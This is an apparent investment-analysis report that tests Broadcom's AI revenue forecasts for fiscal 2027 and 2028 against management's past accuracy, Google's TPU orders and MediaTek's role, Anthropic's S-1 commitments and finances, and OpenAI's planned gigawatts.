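The December 2024 estimate described the size of a market, not a revenue forecast that Broadcom has since beaten. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024) summarizes it as a "SAM", or serviceable addressable market, meaning the sales open to all suppliers of a product that Broadcom could provide. Broadcom had just reported $12.2 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2024. AllMind AI's *AVGO Q4 2024 Earnings Call* attributes the estimate to three large cloud companies' plans to each connect a million XPUs in a single cluster by 2027. Tan claimed only that Broadcom could win a "leading market share" of that business. CRN's *Hyperscalers’ AI Chip Bets Drive Broadcom Bullet Train To $1 Trillion Valuation* reported that two further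 companies were potential customers.

Broadcom's own forecast for fiscal 2027 is now about 28 percent above the top of that range. Much of the difference comes from customers that the estimate left out. Anthropic, which Tan expects to be the largest XPU customer in 2027, became Broadcom's fourth such customer only in 2025. Management was right that the market would be very large but did not foresee who the biggest buyer would be. This record is mildly encouraging about demand in general, but less so about a forecast for 2028 that depends on named companies carrying out particular plans.

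The clearest test of management's one-year forecasts is fiscal 2026, for which its early forecast was far too low. In December 2025, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, Tan said he had suggested six months earlier that AI revenue might grow by 60 or 70 percent in fiscal 2026. From a base of $20 billion, that would have meant $32 billion to $34 billion. The current estimate of $58 billion is 70 to 80 percent higher. By December Tan knew that forecast was out of date but declined to replace it, saying it was hard to pinpoint what 2026 would look like.

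Tan instead gave the order backlog, which included $73 billion of AI orders to be delivered over six quarters, about $20 billion of it for products other than XPUs. Vivek Arya of Bank of America worked out that this meant $50 billion or more in fiscal 2026. Tan called the $73 billion a minimum, because customers typically had to order only six months to a year ahead and could still add orders for the later quarters. They evidently did, since after shipping about $58 billion in the first four quarters, Broadcom would ship the remaining $15 billion by early January 2027 at the November quarter's pace, before the six quarters end. Orders had been arriving quickly even before that call. Broadcom's total backlog, including software, rose from $110 billion in September 2025, according to Alpha Spread, to $162 billion in December.

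None of this tests a forecast for fiscal 2027, because Broadcom has not yet reported a quarter of that year. Management has twice forecast AI chip revenue "above $100 billion" for the year and once "about $115 billion". So far, the increase shows only that management has become more confident.

### Quarterly forecasts and results

Management's forecasts of AI revenue one quarter ahead have been reliable but slightly low. The table covers six of the seven quarters between November 2024 and August 2026, omitting the one that ended in May 2025.

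| Quarter ended | AI revenue | Compared with management's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | About $4.1 billion | About 8% above $3.8 billion |
| August 3, 2025 | $5.2 billion | Above; Tan called AI sales "better than expected" |
| November 2, 2025 | $6.5 billion | Above; Tan again cited better-than-expected AI growth |
| February 1, 2026 | $8.2–8.8 billion | Equal to $8.2 billion or up to 7% above |
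| May 3, 2026 | $10.8 billion | Above, according to Tan |
| August 2, 2026 | $16.7 billion | 4% above $16 billion |

Two of these results are inferred from other figures. In December 2025 management said its $8.2 billion forecast for the following quarter was roughly double the year-earlier figure, which puts AI revenue in the quarter to February 2025 at about $4.1 billion. For the quarter to February 2026, subtracting the May quarter from Tan's half-year figure of about $19 billion leaves $8.2 billion, while the full-year estimate of $58 billion implies $8.8 billion. Tan's remark about August 2025 is in AllMind AI's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call*.

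Revenue outside AI fell short of management's June forecasts for the August quarter. Non-AI chips brought in $4.2 billion against a forecast of $4.5 billion, and software brought in $8.75 billion against a forecast of $8.9 billion. AI revenue beat its forecast by more than the two shortfalls combined, so total revenue still exceeded the $29.4 billion forecast.

The miss in other chips was small. Tan had reported in June that orders for those products exceeded $6 billion in the May quarter, against sales of $4.2 billion, and called this "a clear indication" of a path to full recovery. But sales were flat the next quarter. The orders may still turn into revenue later, but management could not tell from the surge in orders when that would happen. The timing is similarly hard to predict for the $30 billion of AI orders that Broadcom took in during the same three months.

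### How far the record supports the two-year outlook

A good record on quarterly forecasts shows that management knows what its factories and suppliers have in the pipeline, reports it honestly and prefers to forecast slightly less than it expects. Lead times are six months to a year, so customers had placed most of the orders for the November quarter long before Tan gave guidance for it.

By the same reasoning, the record is somewhat relevant to the first half of fiscal 2027, which ends in May, because many of the orders for those months should have existed by September 2026. It is much less relevant to fiscal 2028, most of which was more than a year and a half away when Tan gave the forecast. Whether Broadcom ships $76 billion of AI chips in the autumn of 2028 depends on whether customers can still raise money, finish their buildings and sell what their models produce. Correctly forecasting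 the next quarter's shipments doesn't show whether management can predict those things.

The longer forecasts are a better guide to the likely size of an error. Management's quarterly forecasts have been off by a few percent, while its early estimate for fiscal 2026 was off by more than 70 percent. That estimate was too low, as were nearly all the other forecasts. But they all come from the same two years of rapidly rising AI spending, when almost any cautious forecast would have been too low, so they don't show how accurate management would be if a large customer cut its plans. An error as large as the one for fiscal 2026, in the opposite direction, would leave AI revenue in fiscal 2028 at about $130 billion, roughly what Broadcom would take in if AI revenue stayed at its late 2027 pace.

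Management could also be wrong about 2028 without having been careless. It can know what supply it has secured, but its "line of sight" depends on what six customers will want and be able to pay for, and those customers' plans have changed a great deal in a short time. Tan said in June that Broadcom's visibility had extended only to 2027 three months earlier and now reached 2028, and it may also shorten.

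For the same reasons, if Broadcom reports fourth-quarter AI revenue close to $21.7 billion on December 9, the result would fit the existing record and add little to the case for $230 billion. The forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 should be more useful. Growth at a steady rate through fiscal 2027 would bring that quarter's AI revenue to about $24 billion. If management instead expects no increase from $21.7 billion, revenue would have to grow about 19 percent in each of the remaining three quarters to reach $115 billion for the year. That would still be slower than Broadcom's growth in 2026, but the $115 billion forecast would then depend much more on shipments in the second half of the year.

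## Google's orders and the start of TPU v8i shipments

Google has deployed its own accelerators for about ten years, far longer than the other XPU customers Tan has named. It has hired a second chip designer, Taiwan's MediaTek, and in November 2026 an analyst reported that Google had cut its 2027 orders for Broadcom's newest TPU, the v8i. Google's contribution to the $115 billion forecast therefore depends on how quickly Broadcom can ship the v8i in volume and how Google divides its orders between Broadcom and MediaTek.

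### What Broadcom has shipped

Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom had delivered Ironwood "in high volume" to both Google and Anthropic in the quarter to August 2. Broadcom also began production shipments of v8i to Google that quarter, but Tan didn't expect high-volume shipments until the next quarter, which ended on November 1. TrendForce, a market research firm, described both chips as ramping up, which suggests v8i was further along than Tan indicated.

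Production shipments consist of chips meant for working data centers rather than testing. Their start is good evidence that the design works, but much weaker evidence that Broadcom and its suppliers can make millions of the chips. Production at that scale also depends on how many usable chips each wafer yields and on supplies of memory and packaging. Broadcom doesn't publish sales by chip, but if v8i had only just entered production, most of the TPU revenue in the August quarter must have come from Ironwood.

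The results due on December 9 may not show how well the v8i ramp went. For the November quarter, Tan expected v8i shipments as well as faster Ironwood shipments to Anthropic, continued shipments of OpenAI's Jalapeño and the first production shipments of a new Meta accelerator. Broadcom could reach its forecast of $21.7 billion in AI revenue even if v8i started slowly, so a statement about v8i volumes would be more informative than the total.

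### An inference chip and a training chip

Google announced its eighth TPU generation in April 2026 as two chips, TPU 8i for inference and TPU 8t for training. Broadcom calls them v8i and v8t. In training, thousands of chips process huge batches of data together, so arithmetic speed and the links between chips matter most. In inference, a model writes its answer one small piece at a time. For each piece, the chip must fetch much of the model from memory, and its arithmetic units often sit idle during the fetch.

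*Our eighth generation TPUs*, by Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, describes how the company tried to reduce this waiting. Each v8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM and 384 megabytes of faster memory on the processor itself, three times as much on-chip memory as the previous generation. The on-chip memory is far too small to hold a large model, but it can hold the data the chip is using at a given moment. Google sized it for the KV cache, the data a model stores about text it has already processed.

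Google also doubled the bandwidth between chips to 19.2 terabits per second and rearranged the network so that data passes through fewer chips to reach its destination. This helps with "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the model, often on different chips. A separate circuit handles operations that combine results from many chips.

| | v8i | v8t |
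|---|---|---|
| Main use | Inference | Training |
| High-bandwidth memory per chip | 288 GB | A little over 200 GB |
| Chips in one pod | 1,152 | 9,600 |
| Google's stated gain over the previous generation | 80% more performance per dollar | Nearly 3 times the computing performance per pod |

A pod is a group of chips wired together to work as one machine. Two of the figures can be calculated from others that Vahdat gives. Two petabytes of memory shared among 9,600 chips is a little over 200 gigabytes per chip, and 36 groups of eight boards, with four chips per board, contain 1,152 chips.

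Tan said v8i has more memory than Ironwood, so the switch to v8i will probably lower Broadcom's gross margin further.

Vahdat also wrote that both chips can run various workloads, although each is more efficient at the work it was designed for. Google can therefore use some v8t chips for work it had planned to give v8i, so MediaTek and Broadcom compete more directly than one would expect from the chips' labels. Google promised that both chips would become generally available later in 2026, meaning that its cloud customers could rent them. Google has to receive and install the chips first.

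### Which company works on which chip

Tan said v8i is Broadcom's chip and v8t is MediaTek's, and that Broadcom was shipping v8i first even though work on v8t had started earlier. Vahdat named neither company, so Google's announcement doesn't confirm or contradict this.

Trade reports conflict. The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia*, published around the time of the launch, assigned training to Broadcom and inference to MediaTek. Mujtaba did the same on the technology site Wccftech the week before the launch, in *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips*, and the site repeated it some months later in *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”*.

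The reports all call MediaTek's chip Zebrafish, and those that name Broadcom's call it Sunfish. They differ only over which one Google intended for training. A week after the launch, the research firm Counterpoint matched Zebrafish with v8t in *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). The analyst who reported the order cut in November also attributed v8i to Broadcom and v8t to MediaTek. Tan's version is almost certainly right, since Broadcom knows which chip it ships and the reversed version seems to come from reports written before Google had described the chips. The Next Web also expected v8 chips in late 2027, more than a year after Broadcom began shipping one.

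The claim that v8i overtook v8t has some outside support, mostly from one bank. In January 2026, JPMorgan's Harlan Sur said that Zebrafish had been delayed repeatedly and might not produce its first silicon until spring, according to *Broadcom holds 18 month edge in custom AI chips*. Sur said Google had already evaluated and qualified Sunfish. JPMorgan repeated the point shortly before the September results, 许 reported in *博通财报在即，摩根大通坚定看好*. This time the bank attributed the difficulties to Google's own chip team, which works on v8t under customer-owned tooling, an arrangement in which the customer does more of the design and deals with manufacturers more directly. If so, the delay is weaker evidence about MediaTek's ability than Tan implied, and may instead reflect Google's inexperience with work that Broadcom used to do for it.

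### The agreement of April 2026

Tan said that Google had recently signed a long-term agreement for Broadcom to develop and supply future generations of TPUs and AI networking. He said Broadcom was "planning to deliver" TPUs worth "multi-tens of billions of dollars" in each of the next several years. Tan presented that amount as a plan rather than a contractual commitment, and the phrase could mean either $20 billion or $90 billion a year.

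According to 许, JPMorgan dated the agreement to early April and said that it runs for five years. The bank said Google promised to increase its purchases every year and made Broadcom the core volume-production partner for four TPU generations, v8 to v11. MediaTek already works on v8t, so Broadcom's role isn't exclusive. The promise of yearly increases means little without a starting level, which the bank's account doesn't give. If Google bought $20 billion of TPUs one year and $21 billion the next, it would keep the promise but contribute little to a doubling of Broadcom's AI revenue.

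JPMorgan is also among Broadcom's more optimistic observers. In the same note, it forecast more than $130 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2027, while Broadcom's management forecast $115 billion a few days later.

The agreement may be the long-term contract for custom accelerators that Broadcom counted among its firmly committed sales on May 3. The dates fit, but Broadcom did not name the customer, and it was also making plans with Anthropic. The committed sales totaled $164.6 billion and included other customers and software, so the total is only a very loose upper limit on Google's firm commitments at that date.

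On the September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that Google kept saying it was short of computing capacity, and asked why it was not taking more chips if Broadcom's two largest AI customers were going to be Anthropic and OpenAI. Tan described how those two companies pay for their chips and why they want their own data centers, but did not explain Google's purchases. Google may lack buildings with enough power for more chips, or it may be saving some of its budget for chips from MediaTek.

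### MediaTek's place in later generations

Google has a financial reason to use MediaTek. Counterpoint distinguishes Broadcom's "turnkey" model, in which one supplier delivers the finished chip, from one in which Google buys the parts of the job separately. By switching to the second model, Google hopes to avoid a markup of 15 to 20 percent. That markup can't be Broadcom's whole profit on a TPU if TPUs earn close to its usual margins. A 20 percent markup on cost gives a gross margin of about 17 percent, while the chip revenue Broadcom added between May and August had a margin of roughly 60 percent. The markup probably applies to only part of the price, such as the wafers and memory that Broadcom buys and resells.

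Counterpoint expects MediaTek to ship close to 5 million AI server chips in 2028, more than ten times its 2026 volume and 26 percent of all custom accelerators that year. Most of the growth would come too late to affect Broadcom's fiscal 2027, but it would coincide with the second doubling that Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2028.

MediaTek's next two TPUs are code-named Humufish and Triggerfish. In June 2026 Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who follows Asian electronics suppliers, said that Google had again chosen MediaTek as its exclusive partner for Triggerfish, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL stock dips premarket after breakout week*. Wccftech, citing the research firm FundaAI, reported that Humufish would enter mass production in the third quarter of 2027 and Triggerfish in the fourth, with large volumes in 2028. JPMorgan expects Broadcom's v9 TPU, which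 it counts among the company's sources of growth, to enter production in early 2028. If these dates held, MediaTek would be first in the ninth generation, and Tan's argument that Broadcom is consistently the fastest would look weaker. But MediaTek's previous TPU was late, so it may miss these dates too.

The investment bank Macquarie expects Broadcom's share of revenue from the TPU program to fall from 95 percent in 2026 to 80 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028, according to TMGM's *A Critical Turning Point for the AI Chip Supply Chain*. At those shares, Broadcom's revenue from the program would still rise if the program grew by more than 46 percent from 2026 to 2028, and would roughly double if the program tripled in size.

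Google is also working with Marvell, AMD and the Taiwanese design firms Alchip and GUC, according to JPMorgan. The bank argued that Google had hired them mainly to help its in-house team and to develop chips that work alongside TPUs, and that they do not threaten Broadcom's position as core supplier. However, The Next Web reported that Marvell was discussing an additional inference TPU with Google, which would compete with Broadcom more directly.

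### The reported cut of a million chips

On November 20, 2026, Kuo published a survey of suppliers which found that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of Broadcom's v8i by about one million. Kuo put the cut at about 20 percent of the year's v8i shipments, according to 界面新闻's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). The cut mainly affected a more expensive version called 8i Max, or Whalefish. Kuo also expected Google to take more v8t chips from MediaTek in 2027, though the details were not settled. Broadcom's shares fell 11 percent, according to Seyfferth's *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (2026).

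Kuo didn't attribute the change to problems with v8i or weaker AI demand. Google had said repeatedly in recent months that it would prioritize frontier model development when allocating computing capacity, and both components and data center power were scarce. In a data center with a fixed power supply, every additional training chip leaves less power for inference chips. The explanation is plausible and fits Tan's warning in September that unfinished sites might delay the use of chips.

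The numbers are also plausible. If one million chips is a fifth of the total, Google had planned about 5 million v8i chips for 2027 and now plans about 4 million. In January, Sur thought Google was aiming to deploy 6 million to 7 million TPUs of all kinds that year. The two estimates are compatible if the rest were v8t or Ironwood chips.

Kuo's survey, as 界面新闻 reported it, gives no prices, but Morgan Stanley's estimates allow a rough calculation of the revenue Broadcom might lose from the cut. In a note of November 30, the bank said that Google accounts for less than 40 percent of the AI revenue it expects Broadcom to earn in 2027. The figure appears in 金融界's *摩根士丹利将博通列为半导体行业首选股，取代英伟达，目标价505美元* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, and in Faisal's *Morgan Stanley Dethrones Nvidia, Names Broadcom Its Top Chip Pick* (2026). If that share holds for management's forecast of $115 billion,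 Google would account for less than $46 billion, which is consistent with "multi-tens of billions". Losing a fifth of that would reduce Broadcom's revenue by up to about $9 billion.

The loss could be larger than $9 billion, because the cut fell mostly on the expensive version and Kuo's total for v8i may include chips for Anthropic, which Tan expects to buy more than Google in 2027. If the total does include them, a fifth of all v8i shipments could be worth twice as much, or about $18 billion. Losing $9 billion to $18 billion without replacing any of it would leave AI revenue of $97 billion to $106 billion, close to the "in excess of $100 billion" that Tan forecast in June. Some of the loss would fall in November and December 2027, which are part of Broadcom's fiscal 2028.

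Broadcom might well find another buyer for some of the v8i chips that Google no longer wants. Tan said in September that demand exceeded the $115 billion forecast, and Broadcom could offer the chips to Anthropic, which uses the same chip as Google. Anthropic would need somewhere to install them, however, and the power shortage that Kuo describes at Google may affect Anthropic too. If nobody takes the chips, Broadcom will still have to pay for components it has committed to buy.

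### How much weight Kuo's report deserves

界面新闻's account of the survey includes no comment from Google or Broadcom. Tan's September statements can't refute the survey, because Google could have changed its plans in the eleven weeks since. Both could also be true, because Google could keep a promise to buy more each year and still buy a million fewer chips in 2027 than it had intended.

Supply-chain surveys and company statements tend to be wrong in different ways. Tan knows what Google has ordered, and a chief executive who misleads investors about orders risks legal trouble. But he chooses which facts to mention, and "planning to deliver" allows for the plan to change considerably. Suppliers may notice a cut in production plans weeks before Broadcom has to discuss it. But they have only partial information, and may mistake a delay, a change of version or a move to another supplier for a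 cancellation. Outsiders can't check what Kuo's sources told him.

In September 2023, The Information reported that Google executives had discussed dropping Broadcom as a TPU supplier as early as 2027, after a dispute over prices. Broadcom's shares fell 6 percent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Broadcom falls on report Google discussed dropping firm as AI chip supplier* (2023). With 2027 a few weeks away, Google has instead signed a long-term agreement with Broadcom, though it has also found a second supplier. Investors who concluded that Broadcom would lose the business were wrong, but Google's dissatisfaction with the price seems to have been real.

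Other analysts' views don't settle whether Kuo is right. Morgan Stanley made Broadcom its preferred chip stock ten days after the survey, saying its estimates already allowed for some gains by competitors and the market was growing fast enough for several suppliers. But in July the bank had already called fears about MediaTek overdone, according to TechNews 科技新報's *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026), so its November note mostly repeated an existing view. Macquarie's forecast is in the same direction as Kuo's, but it concerns Broadcom's share of TPU revenue and doesn't confirm a cut of a million chips.

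Google seems likely to shift some orders from v8i to v8t in 2027, since it has both a financial and a technical reason to do so. But Kuo's survey is the only evidence for the size of the cut, and that is not enough to justify subtracting $9 billion or more from the $115 billion forecast. The expected shift still makes Google a less likely source of revenue above the forecast, so more of the growth depends on Anthropic.

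## Anthropic's orders and the forecast that it will overtake Google

Tan said in September that Anthropic is "on track to become our largest XPU customer in 2027" and will "sustain that in 2028". StatementDog and Fierce Network give the same wording. He didn't say whether he meant fiscal or calendar years, or whether he was ranking customers by dollars, gigawatts or chips. The forecast covers only XPUs, so it leaves out the networking products that Google buys from Broadcom. Neither Google nor Anthropic publishes what it buys from Broadcom each year.

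### From a $10 billion order to 10 gigawatts

Broadcom's figures for Anthropic become less binding the further ahead they reach.

| Chips or capacity | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of Ironwood systems | Order, 2025 | Tan named the buyer in December 2025 |
| $11 billion of Ironwood systems | Order, 2025 | Tan, for delivery in late 2026 |
| 1 gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026 | Deployment under way | Tan and Thuener; a five-year lease |
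| About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Agreement, April 2026 | Broadcom's filing; Anthropic announced "multiple gigawatts" |
| 5 gigawatts of v8i in 2027 | Expectation | Tan |
| A further 10 gigawatts in 2028 | Line of sight | Tan |

Broadcom did not at first name the customer behind the $10 billion order. Tan identified it as Anthropic three months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom's stock falls despite another crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2025). The two orders total $21 billion. James reported on the technology site Tom's Hardware that analysts at the bank Mizuho expected Broadcom to earn the same amount from Anthropic in 2026.

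Broadcom probably did not deliver all $21 billion of Anthropic's Ironwood orders by the end of fiscal 2026. If XPUs made up 73 percent of the year's AI revenue, as they did in the August quarter, XPU revenue was about $42 billion. Full delivery would have made Anthropic half of that total and already the largest customer, yet Tan spoke of it reaching first place in 2027. Some of the orders have therefore probably moved into fiscal 2027 and count toward the $115 billion forecast.

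The gigawatt for 2026 is well supported. Anthropic committed to lease the TPU systems for five years, according to the research group Epoch AI, and lenders provided about $35 billion based on that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) announced on April 6 that it had signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, which it expected to come online "starting in 2027". Broadcom was more specific in a securities filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, saying that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts "through Broadcom", beginning in 2027, as part of a larger amount that Anthropic had committed to. Some of the capacity may arrive after 2027.

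Five months later Tan expected 5 gigawatts in 2027 alone. Anthropic may have ordered more since April. Or Tan may be including capacity that Anthropic rents from Google, since the words "through Broadcom" imply that Anthropic gets some of the April capacity another way. In that case Google would be buying some of the chips that Tan attributes to Anthropic. Tan told Blayne Curtis that the 10 gigawatts for 2028 were "just for Anthropic", so Anthropic will use those chips, but it may not be the one paying Broadcom for them.

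### What Anthropic's share prospectus adds

Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its stock market listing, is the best check on Tan's figures because a company is legally liable for misstating its obligations in one. Anthropic published it on October 26, 2026 and amended it several times in November.

The S-1 includes a $125.2 billion commitment for a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the amount lenders provided for the first gigawatt, that would pay for about 3.6 gigawatts. So the lease probably covers the 3.5 gigawatts in Broadcom's April filing, not all 5 gigawatts that Tan expects in 2027.

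Broadcom will accept notes, a form of debt, as payment for up to $42 billion of the rent. The note agreement took effect on March 31, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). In the same fiscal quarter, Broadcom added a long-term contract for custom accelerators to its firmly committed sales. The contract could be Google's supply agreement, but Anthropic's lease is at least as likely. If Broadcom counted the lease in full, Anthropic would account for about three quarters of the $164.6 billion in committed sales that Broadcom reported on May 3.

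The S-1 offers much less support for 10 gigawatts in 2028. Anthropic described additional TPU capacity starting between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, and left it out of its table of obligations (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). At $35 billion a gigawatt, that sum would buy roughly 4 gigawatts, spread over several years.

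The shortfall is not strong evidence against Tan's forecast for 2028, because Anthropic contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. It would not need to contract for December 2028 capacity until the second half of 2027. But on that schedule, it should already have contracts for nearly everything it will deploy in 2027. If Tan's figure of 5 gigawatts is right, Anthropic should already have committed to the capacity beyond the first 3.5 gigawatts.

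Anthropic's total commitments are far larger than its business with Broadcom. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the total from the amendment of November 10. Earlier reports gave figures from about $475 billion upward, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because the filing contains several overlapping measures. The largest suppliers are these:

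| Supplier | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU lease) | $125.2 billion | Five years |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) is the source of the figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is the source of the SpaceX figure. SpaceX supplies Nvidia GPUs, and Amazon has its own accelerator, Trainium. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns each job to whichever of its four chip families suits the job best. It can therefore switch away from Broadcom more easily than Google or OpenAI, which help design the chips they buy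 from Broadcom.

### When Anthropic could buy less

Anthropic can't easily get out of its minimum spending commitments. If it spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Its contract with Microsoft is looser, since Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. According to KSL, certain defaults on the Broadcom lease would make much of the remaining rent due at once and restrict Anthropic's use of the $42 billion of notes.

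Anthropic has more freedom over capacity that it has not yet contracted. Its stated strategy, according to the filing as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic could therefore lease a building today and decide later whether to fill it with TPUs, Trainium chips or GPUs. Most of the 10 gigawatts that Tan expects in 2028 seems to be uncontracted. If Anthropic's sales slowed in 2027, it could buy fewer chips without breaking any contract, and its fixed obligations to other suppliers would leave it less money for Broadcom.

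### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's revenue is growing fast enough to make large purchases plausible. The company took in $16.956 billion in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

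Anthropic's reliance on expensive short-term capacity supports Tan's account of demand, because a company with spare chips would not pay a premium for more. The high price also gives Anthropic a reason to lease TPUs long term as soon as they are ready.

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was only $693 million, so nearly all of the net loss arose outside its day-to-day operations. The operating loss was also small compared with the loss of more than $8 billion that *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported for 2025.

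Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81.34 billion through the sale of 980 million shares on November 18 at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before, shows that existing shareholders planned to sell 23.6 million of those shares. If they sold no more than that, the company itself raised about $79 billion before fees. EconoTimes also reported plans for a separate $26 billion placement of shares.

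Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The $79 billion brings that to about $211 billion, three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following twelve months. Anthropic could pay for its contracted chips in 2027 even if its revenue stopped growing, so lack of money is unlikely to keep it from taking 5 gigawatts.

Anthropic's ability to pay after that depends on its sales. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, which leaves about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. Computing costs were 58% of revenue in the September quarter. At that ratio, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its current rate. It would reach that level in three quarters if it kept growing at its latest pace, but it expects growth to slow. The calculation also includes little or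 nothing for the 10 gigawatts that Tan expects in 2028.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. But its minimum purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, so his remark is weak evidence of how cautious the newer contracts are.

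### Google's four roles

Google designs the TPU and rents TPUs to Anthropic through its cloud business. It also owns part of Anthropic, is a customer for its models and competes with it through Gemini. Broadcom can presumably sell TPUs to Anthropic only with Google's consent, which would explain why all three companies signed the April agreement.

Google owns shares in Anthropic and sells it cloud capacity, so it benefits when Anthropic grows. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments for Google's cloud average about $16.5 billion a year. But Google also competes with Anthropic, which gives it a reason to keep scarce chips for itself. Forlini reported that Anthropic had warned investors that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn about its business from the capacity it orders.

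Google's shareholding gives it little formal control. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", and its founders' company controls 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Google has more influence as a supplier and funder. It can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, according to Rijo, though the published contract omits the targets. Anthropic could therefore lose that funding just when its sales were falling short.

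### Vivek Arya's question

Tan did not answer Arya's question about Google's purchases. Arya also asked how much say the frontier labs have over their chips when cloud companies and investors provide the buildings and the money. Tan conceded that the labs rely on other companies' clouds in the short term, but said this will change. The S-1 supports that claim, since Anthropic has begun leasing chips and buildings directly. Tan also said that each gigawatt could bring a lab $30 billion of revenue a year, which is a reason for Broadcom to help with financing.

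The unanswered question matters because Google can pay for its chips without help. A shortage of buildings with power remains the most likely reason for its smaller purchases. MediaTek also supplies Google, so Google could rank below Anthropic among Broadcom's customers and still receive more TPUs in total. Google rents some of its TPUs to Anthropic, which adds to its own shortage and makes the two customers' demand hard to separate. If Anthropic's sales fell, Google might need fewer TPUs too.

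### How much Anthropic must buy to rank first

In March, Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027. That works out to $12 billion for each of the 3.5 gigawatts in the April filing, though Mizuho may have assumed a different capacity because it made its estimate before the filing. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would bring in roughly $60 billion.

If Morgan Stanley's estimate of Google's share applies to management's forecast, Google would account for less than $46 billion. Anthropic would then need at most 3.8 gigawatts to rank first, well below the 5 that Tan expects. But $60 billion from Anthropic and $46 billion from Google would leave only $9 billion for OpenAI, Meta and everyone else, too little given that OpenAI has contracted for 1.3 gigawatts. Either Google will buy much less than $46 billion, or Broadcom expects to ship some of Anthropic's 5 gigawatts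 after fiscal 2027 ends.

The reported cut in Google's v8i orders would make Tan's predicted ranking more likely. A $9 billion cut would lower Google's total to at most $37 billion, which Anthropic could pass with about 3.1 gigawatts. If Broadcom sold the unwanted chips to Anthropic, the gap would widen. Anthropic could therefore become the largest customer even if its purchases fell $23 billion short of what 5 gigawatts implies, so the ranking is a poor test of the $115 billion forecast.

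How much Anthropic buys is a better test, and outsiders can now follow it more closely because Anthropic, as a listed company, must publish quarterly accounts. If it is on course for 5 gigawatts in 2027, those accounts should show tens of billions of dollars of signed TPU leases starting during the year.

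## OpenAI's planned 5 gigawatts and the other customers' orders

Tan expects OpenAI to become Broadcom's second-largest XPU customer in 2028, after Anthropic. In September he reported "line of sight" for OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts in 2028, nearly four times its 1.3 gigawatts for 2027. OpenAI therefore matters much more to the $230 billion forecast for fiscal 2028 than to the $115 billion forecast for fiscal 2027. The 5 gigawatts cover Jalapeño and its successor together, and Tan did not say that OpenAI had contracted for that capacity.

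### The agreement for 10 gigawatts

OpenAI (2025) announced the program with Broadcom on October 13, 2025. OpenAI would design accelerators with a total capacity of 10 gigawatts, and Broadcom would help develop them and deploy them in racks between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. The two companies already had agreements on developing and supplying the chips, but for the racks they had signed only a term sheet, a summary of proposed terms that is usually not binding. *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) reported that the deal included no investment or stock and that OpenAI would not say how it would pay.

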